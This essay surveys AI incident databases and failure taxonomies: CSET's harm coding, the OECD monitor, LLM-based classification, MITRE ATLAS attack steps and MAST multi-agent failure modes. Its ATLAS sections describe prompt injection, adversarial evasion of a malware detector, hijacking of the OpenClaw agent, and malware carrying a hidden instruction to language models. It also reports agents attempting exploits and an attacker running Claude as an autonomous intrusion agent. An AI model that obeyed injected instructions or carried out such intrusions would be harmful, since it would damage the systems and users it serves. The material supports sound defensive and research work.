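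A researcher who wants to know how many people lost money needs categories of harm, while an engineer who wants to prevent similar incidents needs categories of technical failure. The engineer's categories don't fit many deepfake scams, because the software that made the fake video worked as designed. If AIID made one taxonomy official, it would either leave out what one of these users needs or be so large that few people could apply it.

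Under the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a taxonomy added to the AI Incident Database should have categories that fit the database's incidents, have definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and not substantially duplicate an existing taxonomy. The policy favors contributors who will keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents. A mapping to other major taxonomies is desirable but optional, so several groups can classify the same incident without stating how their categories correspond. Their classifications still refer to the same event and evidence, so a researcher can check how two taxonomies treated the same case.

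### What CSET's coders looked for

CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its staff coded about 100 AIID incidents with a first taxonomy, then used that experience to write a general framework and a second taxonomy based on it. Hoffmann and Frase define AI harm through four elements, all of which must be present:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or the natural environment, that experienced
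2. a harm event or harm issue, which has
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element is the hardest to judge. Hoffmann and Frase compare the Uber crash with a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check, so they do not count it as AI harm. They count the Uber crash because the car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised Herzberg late. A coder with only the first day's news would not have known this.

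The taxonomy then separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. It includes injury, even one as minor as scraped skin, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, although its consequences may be. For AIID, CSET chose to track three intangible harms: detrimental content such as hate speech and misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It left psychological harm and privacy violations for possible later editions.

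Coders disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

CSET also records whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred, or was only possible. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light. This is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty, since the same fault could hurt someone later. CSET does not make these distinctions for intangible harm, because AIID's reports rarely contain enough detail to tell whether such harm occurred or only might have.

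On the severity scale in CSET's first edition, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, harm was "severe" if a small number of people were killed or almost killed. Herzberg's death and a pedestrian's narrow escape could therefore get the same grade. The second edition separates the two cases, which is more informative, but it has no severity scale. Hoffmann and Frase left that for later work.

Many incidents that the AI Incident Database (AIID) accepted did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of the 82 coded incidents in information and communication qualified, but only 6 of the 15 in education did. Anyone who downloads CSET's labels has to decide whether to keep the incidents that did not qualify, and that choice will change the totals a lot.

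Two CSET annotators independently coded each incident. A colleague then reviewed their work, and the team checked a random selection before publication. To keep the annotators focused on the same details, the taxonomy includes plain questions about the setting, such as whether physical objects were involved and whether the event was a test. Paeth and colleagues report that these questions reduced but did not eliminate differences between annotators.

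Two careful people could code the autonomy field differently for the same incident. Level 1 means that a system operates without simultaneous human oversight, and Level 2 means that a person actively observes it and can override it. News that the Uber car had a safety driver suggests Level 2. Later news that she was watching television makes Level 1 at least as reasonable, because she could override the car but wasn't actively observing it.

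### The cost of coding by hand

CSET developed and applied its taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. CSET (2023), in notes it later updated, reports coding nearly 300 incidents in total. Paeth and colleagues found 214 incidents coded with the second taxonomy in AIID, which then held more than 750 incidents, so even the higher count covers well under half of the database.

CSET coded nearly 300 incidents in two years, or about 12 a month. AIID added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month, so at CSET's pace a team would need roughly a year to code one quarter's additions. This comparison somewhat understates how fast human coders can work, because CSET spent part of the two years developing the taxonomy, and a larger team could have worked faster. CSET's notes do not give a reason for stopping, but using two annotators and a review for every incident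 takes a lot of labor. The work also never ends, because new incidents keep arriving and the team must decide whether to recode old ones each time the definitions change.

A taxonomy can also mislead users without their noticing once coding stops. AIID still displays CSET's labels alongside its newer incidents, so a user who filters by them will see almost nothing from after the coding ended. That drop reflects the end of the project and isn't evidence that AI became less harmful.

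### Two other ways to collect incidents

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another collection maintained by hand from public reports. It is broader than AIID because it also includes controversies and automated systems that some people would not call AI. Its harm taxonomy has 9 categories and 69 subcategories. Having so many subcategories can preserve distinctions that CSET's shorter list would merge, such as those between kinds of psychological harm, but it also gives coders more chances to misclassify a harm.

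The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies much more on software. It takes news from a commercial feed, groups articles about the same event, and automatically labels each event as an incident, a hazard, complementary information about an earlier event, a beneficial use of AI, or unrelated. The OECD displays an AI-generated explanation with each label. In one of these, the software labels the funding of AI-enabled weapons a hazard because the weapons could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so.

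| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the stories | The public and the editors | People working from public reports | Software that reads a news feed |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played an important role | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards) |
| Who decides | Editors | People who maintain the collection | Software, with an AI-generated explanation |

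The explanations make the software's decisions easier to inspect, including questionable ones. In one case the OECD monitor labelled an account of job losses an incident, although its explanation described the information as unverified and anonymous. An AIID editor would have to decide whether that evidence was adequate, and could reject the report or describe the losses as alleged. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

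The automatic approach collects far more records. The OECD's monitor had more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026, while the highest incident ID on AIID's front page two months later was 1828. The OECD's total includes warnings about harm that had not happened, many of which AIID would treat as issues or leave out, so the OECD has not necessarily found nine times as much harm.

The two hand-maintained collections, AIID and AIAAIC, also differ. Hoffmann and Frase noted in 2023 that both had grown steeply but their totals differed substantially, probably because they defined and collected incidents differently. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* finds conflicting definitions across all three databases.

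### Letting a language model do the coding

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID and automates only the coding. Its creator, Mylius, gives two reasons for using a large language model in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The model can keep up with a growing number of incidents, and it can recode old ones when someone changes a taxonomy or wants to combine databases that used different ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, more than five times as many as CSET's annotators coded.

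In the 2025 design, the tracker sends each incident to the model twice. In the first step, the model reads all the raw reports, writes a summary, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from the list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misclassify some incidents. The separation should stop angry commentary from raising the severity score, but the model can't rate a harm that it failed to list in the first step.

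The tracker uses five taxonomies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026):

- the Causal Taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository;
- the repository's domains;
- its subdomains;
- severity, with a separate score for each of ten types of harm;
- the EU AI Act's risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable.

The severity scores come from CSET's work and add important information, because the MIT domains classify kinds of risk and have no category for deaths or financial loss. Incident 4 is under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, and a chatbot that gives someone bad tax advice could be there too. A score for physical harm distinguishes the two cases, on a scale that the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

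For each incident, the tracker also stores a short justification of its choices and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information to code reliably. A person checking a suspicious label can start with these. So far, the MIT team has compared the tracker with expert reviewers only in a pilot on ten incidents.

The model must assign one category in each taxonomy, as the repository's human coders do. It assigned the Uber crash to 7.3, but the distracted safety driver would also fit 5.1, which covers relying on AI too much or unsafely. AIID lists the crash's causal codes as AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment, and marks them as machine-classified. A user who saw only those codes would not learn that a person was supposed to be watching the road. The MIT team has suggested scoring how relevant every category is, which would let the record show both problems.

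The timing code depends on how the project defines timing, which is inconsistent. On AIID's page, timing means the stage at which the risk occurs, and the crash occurred once the car was on the road. The June 2026 update describes timing as the stage that the harm stems from. Uber's failure to program the car for jaywalkers came earlier, so Pre-deployment would be a better code under that description.

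Better instructions could fix that problem, but they can't supply facts missing from the reports. Developers rarely publish how they built a system, and journalists can seldom find out, so the model often has to infer intent and cause from a description of the outcome. For a famous case such as the Uber crash, it may use facts from its training data that are not in the reports, which would make its label look better supported than it is.

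On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus carrying passengers in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. AIID recorded it as Incident 1825 from a notice in which the city said the cause was unknown. A language model working from that notice can properly code the cause only as unclear. The code can improve only if investigators publish their findings, someone adds them to AIID as a new report, and the tracker processes the incident again.

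## How MITRE ATLAS describes an attack

Attack catalogues are less often missing facts than incident databases are, because many of the attackers are researchers who record each step they take. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) uses such records to break attacks on AI systems into steps.

ATLAS gets its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 categories of attacker aims came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE (2021).

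### Aims, methods and the links between them

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* data file (2026) has 16 *tactics*, 101 *techniques* and 77 *sub-techniques*. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords) or Exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving that goal. In LLM Prompt Injection, for example, an attacker gets instructions into the text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. Its sub-techniques are narrower versions in which the attacker types the instructions in directly, hides them in an outside source such as a web page, or plants them for a later event to trigger.

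The file also has *mitigations*, which are defences, and *case studies*, each describing one attack. Five types of relation connect all these entries.

| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves | A technique to a tactic | LLM Prompt Injection achieves Execution |
| Specializes | A sub-technique to a technique | Indirect prompt injection specializes LLM Prompt Injection |
| Mitigates | A mitigation to a technique | Checking an agent's inputs and outputs mitigates LLM Prompt Injection |
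| Employs | A case study to a technique, with the tactic and the next step | A test by Palo Alto Networks employs Create Proxy AI Model |
| Sequences | The whole matrix to its tactics, in order | Reconnaissance comes first and Impact last |

Most techniques achieve one tactic, but eight of the 101 achieve two or three. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to use its tools for them may want to run code, gain extra permissions or reach another system. This overlap would break Nickerson and colleagues' rule that categories should be mutually exclusive, but it causes few problems in ATLAS because each step of a case study is labelled with the tactic the attacker was pursuing.

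Fourteen of the 16 tactics carry the ID of an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are specific to AI: AI Model Access covers gaining a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by training a copy to practise on. Describing a real attack usually requires both catalogues. In one exercise against an internal Microsoft cloud service, the company's testers combined ordinary ATT&CK steps, such as finding a valid account, with steps aimed at the AI model. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for ATT&CK, list 227 techniques for business systems alone in October 2026, so repeating them all in ATLAS would make little sense. The links need upkeep, though. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, but the July ATLAS file still lists it as a single tactic.

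### One attack in six steps

The first case study in the file comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Malware on an infected computer often contacts its owner's server for instructions, and security companies train models to recognise that traffic. In 2020 the company's researchers tested whether malicious traffic could get past such a model. They built one with data and performance similar to those of their own product, then attacked it. MITRE records the attack like this:

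| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search preprint repositories | Found a paper describing a typical detection model |
| 2 | Resource Development | Acquire datasets | Obtained about 60 million samples of harmless and malicious traffic |
| 3 | AI Attack Staging | Create a proxy model | Trained a stand-in for the target |
| 4 | AI Attack Staging | Craft adversarial data | Altered malicious samples so that they might pass as harmless |
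| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Test the attack | Tried the samples on the model and adjusted them |
| 6 | Defense Evasion | Evade the model | Got the model to label malicious traffic as harmless |

The researchers' model recognised malicious traffic samples with more than 99% confidence. After they altered the samples, it labelled them harmless with more than 80% confidence.

An incident database would probably record only the last row, as a detector that missed malware. The other rows show defenders where they could intervene. This attack gives them few chances, because the attacker can read papers, collect data and train a stand-in model without touching the target. MITRE warns that this offline preparation is hard to mitigate. The defender could make the sixth step harder, or limit how often an outsider can try samples on the real model.

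The steps in the case study don't follow the order of the matrix, in which Defense Evasion is eighth and AI Attack Staging thirteenth. The matrix order is a page-layout convention. Each step in the case study links to the next, which gives the order of events.

### A grade for the evidence

In September 2025 MITRE added a *maturity* field to each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

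- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Most other catalogues have no equivalent. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, a speculative danger and a well-documented one look the same unless the user goes back to the sources. A company with a small security budget can filter the ATLAS matrix and start with the techniques attackers have already used.

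The grades don't measure how common a technique is. One real incident is enough for Realized, and because the definitions are in the past tense, a technique seems to keep its grade even after developers fix the systems it worked on. In its report on the OpenClaw agent, MITRE (2026) treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. That's reasonable for a rough ordering, but a technique that one criminal tried once would rank above one that works easily in every demonstration but nobody has yet been caught using.

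MITRE labels each case study either Incident or Exercise. Only 14 of the first 45 are incidents, and the ten most recent are all exercises, so the collection mainly shows what security researchers can do. The distinction between the labels is unclear. MITRE used Incident when an outside researcher got into a private code repository at the facial recognition company Clearview AI and found working credentials, but Exercise when another outsider extracted a working access key from MathGPT, a public maths chatbot. An attack can be labelled an incident even if it fails. One such case study describes malware containing a hidden instruction to language models to report that they had found no malware, which didn't fool any of the models researchers tried it on.

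Mitigations have no evidence grade. A user can find out whether an attack has worked in practice, but the file doesn't record whether anyone has tested the defence against it.

### How entries get in

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. Many proposals come through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) names 16 contributing organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. It attributes more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to the phase of the project that ended in spring 2026. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases.

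| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not stated | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | Up to 37 | Up to 68 |

The last two July figures come from the numbering of the entries, and would be slightly too high if MITRE has withdrawn any.

Many recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE and the security company Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, such as poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to extract data. They also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, which shows how quickly the vocabulary was becoming outdated. A month later MITRE added the tactic Lateral Movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others. According to its definition, agents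 are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

MITRE can also publish quickly when a new product becomes popular. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts across its users' systems without continuous supervision. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, security researchers reported four ways to take it over or turn it against its user, including a malicious add-on and instructions hidden in a web page. On 9 February, MITRE published a report that mapped all four to ATLAS and included seven new techniques. For three of the techniques in the report, mitigations are listed only as still under investigation. Publishing then seems right, since defenders benefit from a common name for an attack even before they have a remedy.

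MITRE also drew a graph of the four attacks to find the techniques that recur. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these chokepoints, because blocking one would disrupt several attacks. They include prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration. Blocking these techniques is a sensible way to start defending OpenClaw, but "likeliest" is too strong, because we can't tell from four attacks found by researchers which techniques criminals will choose.

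### Mapping 832 real accounts

The best test of this kind of framework on real data used ATT&CK instead of ATLAS, because the attackers were using AI as a tool. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Anthropic's model Claude, extracted the techniques from the summary, and mapped them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

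Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the banned accounts, 574 (69%) used it to develop tools, usually malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. With a shared vocabulary, another AI company could map its own banned accounts to the same techniques and see whether its attackers behaved differently.

Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but this may partly reflect how the observations were selected. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail to map to ATT&CK, then searched the summaries for the kinds of behavior ATT&CK describes. Either step could have excluded activity that fitted the framework badly. Guru and colleagues also don't report whether a second coder would have assigned the same techniques.

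The categories left out information that matters for judging risk. The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score, which means it explains about 7% of the variation in scores.

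For example, the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk ones used more than 30. It stood out because it ran Claude as an agent, which scanned networks, chose what to probe next and used stolen credentials to move further in, mostly without waiting for a person. People set the direction and handled the final extraction of data. ATT&CK had IDs for the individual steps but not for an AI system choosing and connecting them.

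The score is Anthropic's own, so a weak correlation with it could partly result from a flaw in the score. But the GTG-1002 comparison doesn't depend on the score, because the break-ins happened and a list of techniques wouldn't have distinguished the group from much less dangerous ones.

In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK. Adding techniques can solve only part of this problem, because each technique describes one step and orchestration is a property of the whole sequence. This is why Guru and colleagues ask for cross-cutting categories. ATLAS has a slight advantage because its case studies record which step led to which. But it has no field for who or what decided to take the next step, so it would record the same sequence for a human team and an autonomous agent that did the same things.

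### What the links can explain

ATLAS is an ontology as well as a taxonomy because it states how its categories are related. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE has built a Knowledge Graph that users can query. A user could ask a version of the earlier question about which losses human approval would have prevented. The query would start from the mitigation Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, follow its links to techniques such as destroying data through an agent's tools, and return the case studies that involve those techniques.

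The answer would only be a list of attacks that MITRE expects approval to help against. MITRE links mitigations to techniques in general, and a defence that works against one use of a technique can be useless against another. For example, MITRE lists Deepfake Detection as a mitigation for evading an AI model, which makes sense if the model is a face scanner. A program that followed the same link from the Palo Alto Networks case would recommend deepfake detection for network traffic. Each link comes with a sentence of explanation, which would keep a human reader from making this mistake.

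*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the AI system's life when they occur. This makes it more useful than ATLAS for comparing whole attacks, but the steps in ATLAS make it easier to work out where to stop one.

Both frameworks cover only incidents with an attacker. All 16 tactic definitions in ATLAS begin with the words "The adversary is", so the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg falls outside it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services in under an hour, with no attacker involved. ATLAS does have a sub-technique for making an agent waste resources and a mitigation that caps an agent's repetitions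 and spending. The cap would have worked just as well here, but the accident can't be an ATLAS case study because nobody caused it on purpose.

Misaligned behaviour is excluded for a similar reason. In the Epoch AI incident, a coder could use ATT&CK to label the individual exploits that the agents attempted, but would have to treat the agents as the adversary or invent a human one. Either choice would prejudge whether the agents were pursuing a goal of their own, misreading their task or following a careless instruction.

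ATLAS also includes little about why a model is susceptible. One case study concerns chatbots that recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for users to download it. MITRE records that similar models may invent the same name, which makes the attack practical. The case study describes the attacker's method well but doesn't explain what mechanism inside the models leads them to invent the same name.

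Many defenders can use ATLAS without knowing why a model obeys injected instructions. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once the agent has read untrusted text, which limits the damage from prompt injection whatever the reason the model obeys. Someone trying to train a model to ignore such instructions would need to know the reason, and would have to look outside ATLAS to find it.

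## How failure-mode taxonomies are built from agent traces

The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill got stuck in a loop, but the news story doesn't show why. The agent may have forgotten what it had already done, misread an error message, or had no rule for when to stop. A trace would help distinguish these causes, because a coder can point to the line where the run went wrong and someone else can check it.

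*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tools for testing groups of agents, describes runs that timed out even though one agent had found the correct answer. The traces show that this agent passed the answer on, but a second agent, whose job was to revise the plan, kept rejecting it until time ran out. An incident database would record the timeout, and anyone who saw only that would probably guess that the task was too hard. With the traces, a developer can see the repeated rejection and could try to fix it.

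### Building MAST

The best-known taxonomy built from traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) derives it from 150 traces of systems in which several language-model agents share a task, often in roles such as programmer and reviewer.

Six experts annotated the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They used open coding, marking each place where something went wrong and describing it in their own words, with no preset list of categories. They compared each new failure with those they had already described, grouped similar ones, and continued until further traces revealed no new kinds of failure. Slattery and colleagues applied the same approach, grounded theory, to published lists of risks.

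The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below, from the October 2025 version of the paper, are shares of all failures found in a larger set of traces. One run can contain several failures.

| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
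| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo steps they had already finished | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
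| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and doesn't share it | 0.85% |
| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something different from what it reasoned it should do | 13.2% |
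| Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and misses the error | 9.1% |

"Misalignment" here means that agents in a team fail to work together. It does not refer to conflict between an AI system's goals and human ones, which subdomain 7.1 of the MIT repository covers.

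In one of the paper's examples, a supervisor agent tried to log in to an account with the wrong kind of username. Another agent, which operated a phone, had access to instructions that said the username should be a phone number, but it never told the supervisor. The supervisor never asked, and it gave up after several failed attempts. A coder can mark this as information withholding (2.4) by the phone agent, failure to ask for clarification (2.2) by the supervisor, or both.

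The shares within the three groups total about 44%, 32% and 24%. Anyone citing these figures should check which version of the paper they come from, because earlier ones still circulate. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives the earlier 42%, 37% and 21%.

### What a kappa of 0.88 means here

Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 between experts, which is very high for a task like this. Three annotators first applied a draft of the taxonomy separately to five traces, and their kappa was only 0.24. They then discussed their disagreements and split, merged, added and deleted failure modes until they agreed about all five traces. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five, and the published 0.88 is the average of those two later rounds.

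Using new traces each time was a good decision because it ruled out annotators having memorised the answers. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, used a weaker check. After its codebook stabilised, two of the authors recoded all 154 failed runs and gave identical codes to 93.5% of them. This is evidence that the authors could apply their own codebook consistently to those runs, but not that the codebook works well on new ones.

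Even with new traces, the 0.88 measures agreement among three people who had spent hours settling what the categories mean. Someone who downloads MAST gets the definitions, most of which are a sentence long, without the discussions behind them. In the phone case, the original annotators may have shared a habit of marking both failures, or of marking only the one that happened first, but a newcomer would have to guess. Agreement among newcomers probably lies somewhere between 0.88 and the first-round score of 0.24, which was based on draft definitions that were worse than the final ones. Measuring it would take coders who had no part in writing the taxonomy.

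Discussion also raised agreement in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors in single answers instead of the more complex agent traces. Two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before they discussed the definitions, and agreement rose to 88.2% afterwards.

Ten traces are also too few to test all 14 modes. Information withholding makes up less than 1% of failures, so it may have appeared once or not at all in those rounds. The annotators could have agreed that it was absent even if they defined it differently.

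### A model takes over the coding

Reading 15,000 lines per trace is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label the traces. They gave it the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

The kappa is more informative than the accuracy because the model answers 14 yes-or-no questions per trace, one for each failure mode, and most of the answers are no. If a typical run contained two failures, a coder who always answered no would be right 86% of the time. The o1 annotator found only 77% of the failures that the experts had marked. Without the worked examples, kappa was much lower, at 0.58.

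This annotator then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, and the shares in the table come from that larger set. The shares therefore reflect its mistakes, and if it missed some modes more often than others, those modes look rarer than they are. This wouldn't change the broad picture much, but I wouldn't rely on the ranking of modes only a percentage point or two apart.

### What newer models do

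The systems in Cemri and colleagues' 2025 study ran on models such as GPT-4o. Later studies find the same kinds of failure in very different proportions.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, applied MAST to a system in which a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work and can get advice from a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They trained a small controller to decide when to ask. On a set of real software bugs, the cheaper model alone solved 18% of tasks, and verification failures were the main problem in 86% of its failed runs. With the controller, it solved 48%, and verification failures were the main problem in 34% of the remaining failed runs. The most common problem was now ignored input (2.5), at 58%, where the cheaper model received advice but didn't act on it.

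Across all of Sowietzki and colleagues' experiments, ignored input accounted for 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in MAST's own data. Differences in system design and counting could help explain the gap, so it doesn't show that Gemini 3 ignores input more than GPT-4o did. An agent can't ignore advice it never receives, and once the controller had removed many of the verification failures, the remaining failures made up a larger share. Sowietzki and colleagues also focus on one main failure per run, while MAST counts every failure. They conclude that a failure profile describes the whole system and not the models inside it, which seems right.

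Their labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that gave the advice. A human check confirmed the model's main label on 35 of 40 runs, but on only 7 of the 10 that used the controller, which matter most for the finding about ignored advice.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of investigative agents. Incorrect verification (MAST 3.3) appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. So checking remains a weak point in newer models, but a run can contain a MAST failure and still succeed. The paper's overall prevalence rates match those Cemri and colleagues had already published, so only the comparison between failed and successful runs adds new evidence.

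Other researchers use MAST to decide where to put safeguards. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three groups of failures to three places for human checks: the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the work finished.

### Failures that MAST doesn't fit

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of one model forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They kept the model and its tools the same and changed only how the copies worked together. One market was on whether Renate Reinsve would get a Best Actress nomination, which she did. The market price implied a probability of 87%, and four of the five arrangements gave between 83% and 87%. In the fifth, the copies had to reach a consensus, and they converged on 35% after starting from different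 estimates.

No single MAST mode describes this failure. If anything, the agents gave too much weight to each other's views, and MAST has no mode for that. It does have modes for ignoring other agents, drifting off the task and withholding information, but the agents didn't do either of the first two, and there is no sign of the third.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also object that developers can't use MAST to predict which of the 14 failures a given design is likely to produce. They wrote down their own prediction for each arrangement in advance, and three of the five held up. Their paper also shows how a category can change meaning when someone else uses it. They describe MAST's inter-agent misalignment group as including conflicting objectives and "state desynchronization", but neither is among the six modes MAST lists there.

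Another mismatch arises when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have private information and represent separate parties, and compares each of its failure modes with the nearest one in MAST. Some have no equivalent, and others change meaning. Suppose a buyer's agent refuses to tell a seller's agent the most the buyer would pay. This could count as information withholding under MAST, even though the buyer wants that figure kept private.

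The same paper finds no counterpart for three MAST modes, including step repetition, on the grounds that they presuppose a shared process. That may be true of its own data but not in general, since an agent can repeat itself without sharing a process, as the accounting agent did.

### Same definitions, different labels

When models classify the failures, the choice of model affects the results. Ma and colleagues gave three models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types (their own list, not MAST). The models often agreed about whether a response was right, but agreed much less about what type of failure a wrong one was.

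In one run, the agents apologised and said that their tools couldn't determine which country a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly came from. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an empty prediction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. Both had the information they needed to read the response correctly, but a refusal is neither blank nor a false statement about a country, so a coder has to choose between two categories that don't quite fit. A written rule for refusals would fix this case, but better models might not, because two very capable coders could still choose differently.

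*BenchTrace* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label failures separately in agents' runs on six kinds of task. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. These scores cover only failures that both models had located in roughly the same steps and considered central, so the disagreement was over how to classify failures both had found. The paper attributes the low scores on two of the tasks to their more complicated taxonomies. Human experts settled the conflicts.

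### A taxonomy of failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy that does have a category for the Best Actress forecast. They studied debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. From 7,300 runs, they selected 3,211 that had more than one round and ended with the wrong answer.

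The team chose six broad headings in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. Two small OpenAI models then summarised each failed debate, tagged what went wrong and proposed narrower categories. Software grouped the tags that fitted no category, a model suggested new categories for them, and the team split any category that grew too large. People removed redundant categories along the way. The finished taxonomy has 24 categories under the six headings, and some of these categories are divided further. One category is premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer before checking it.

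This method can process far more traces than six experts could read, but the headings limit what it can find. A team that starts with the headings "consensus" and "recovery" will describe failures in those terms. The method also subdivides the failures that are common in its sample, which aren't necessarily the serious ones.

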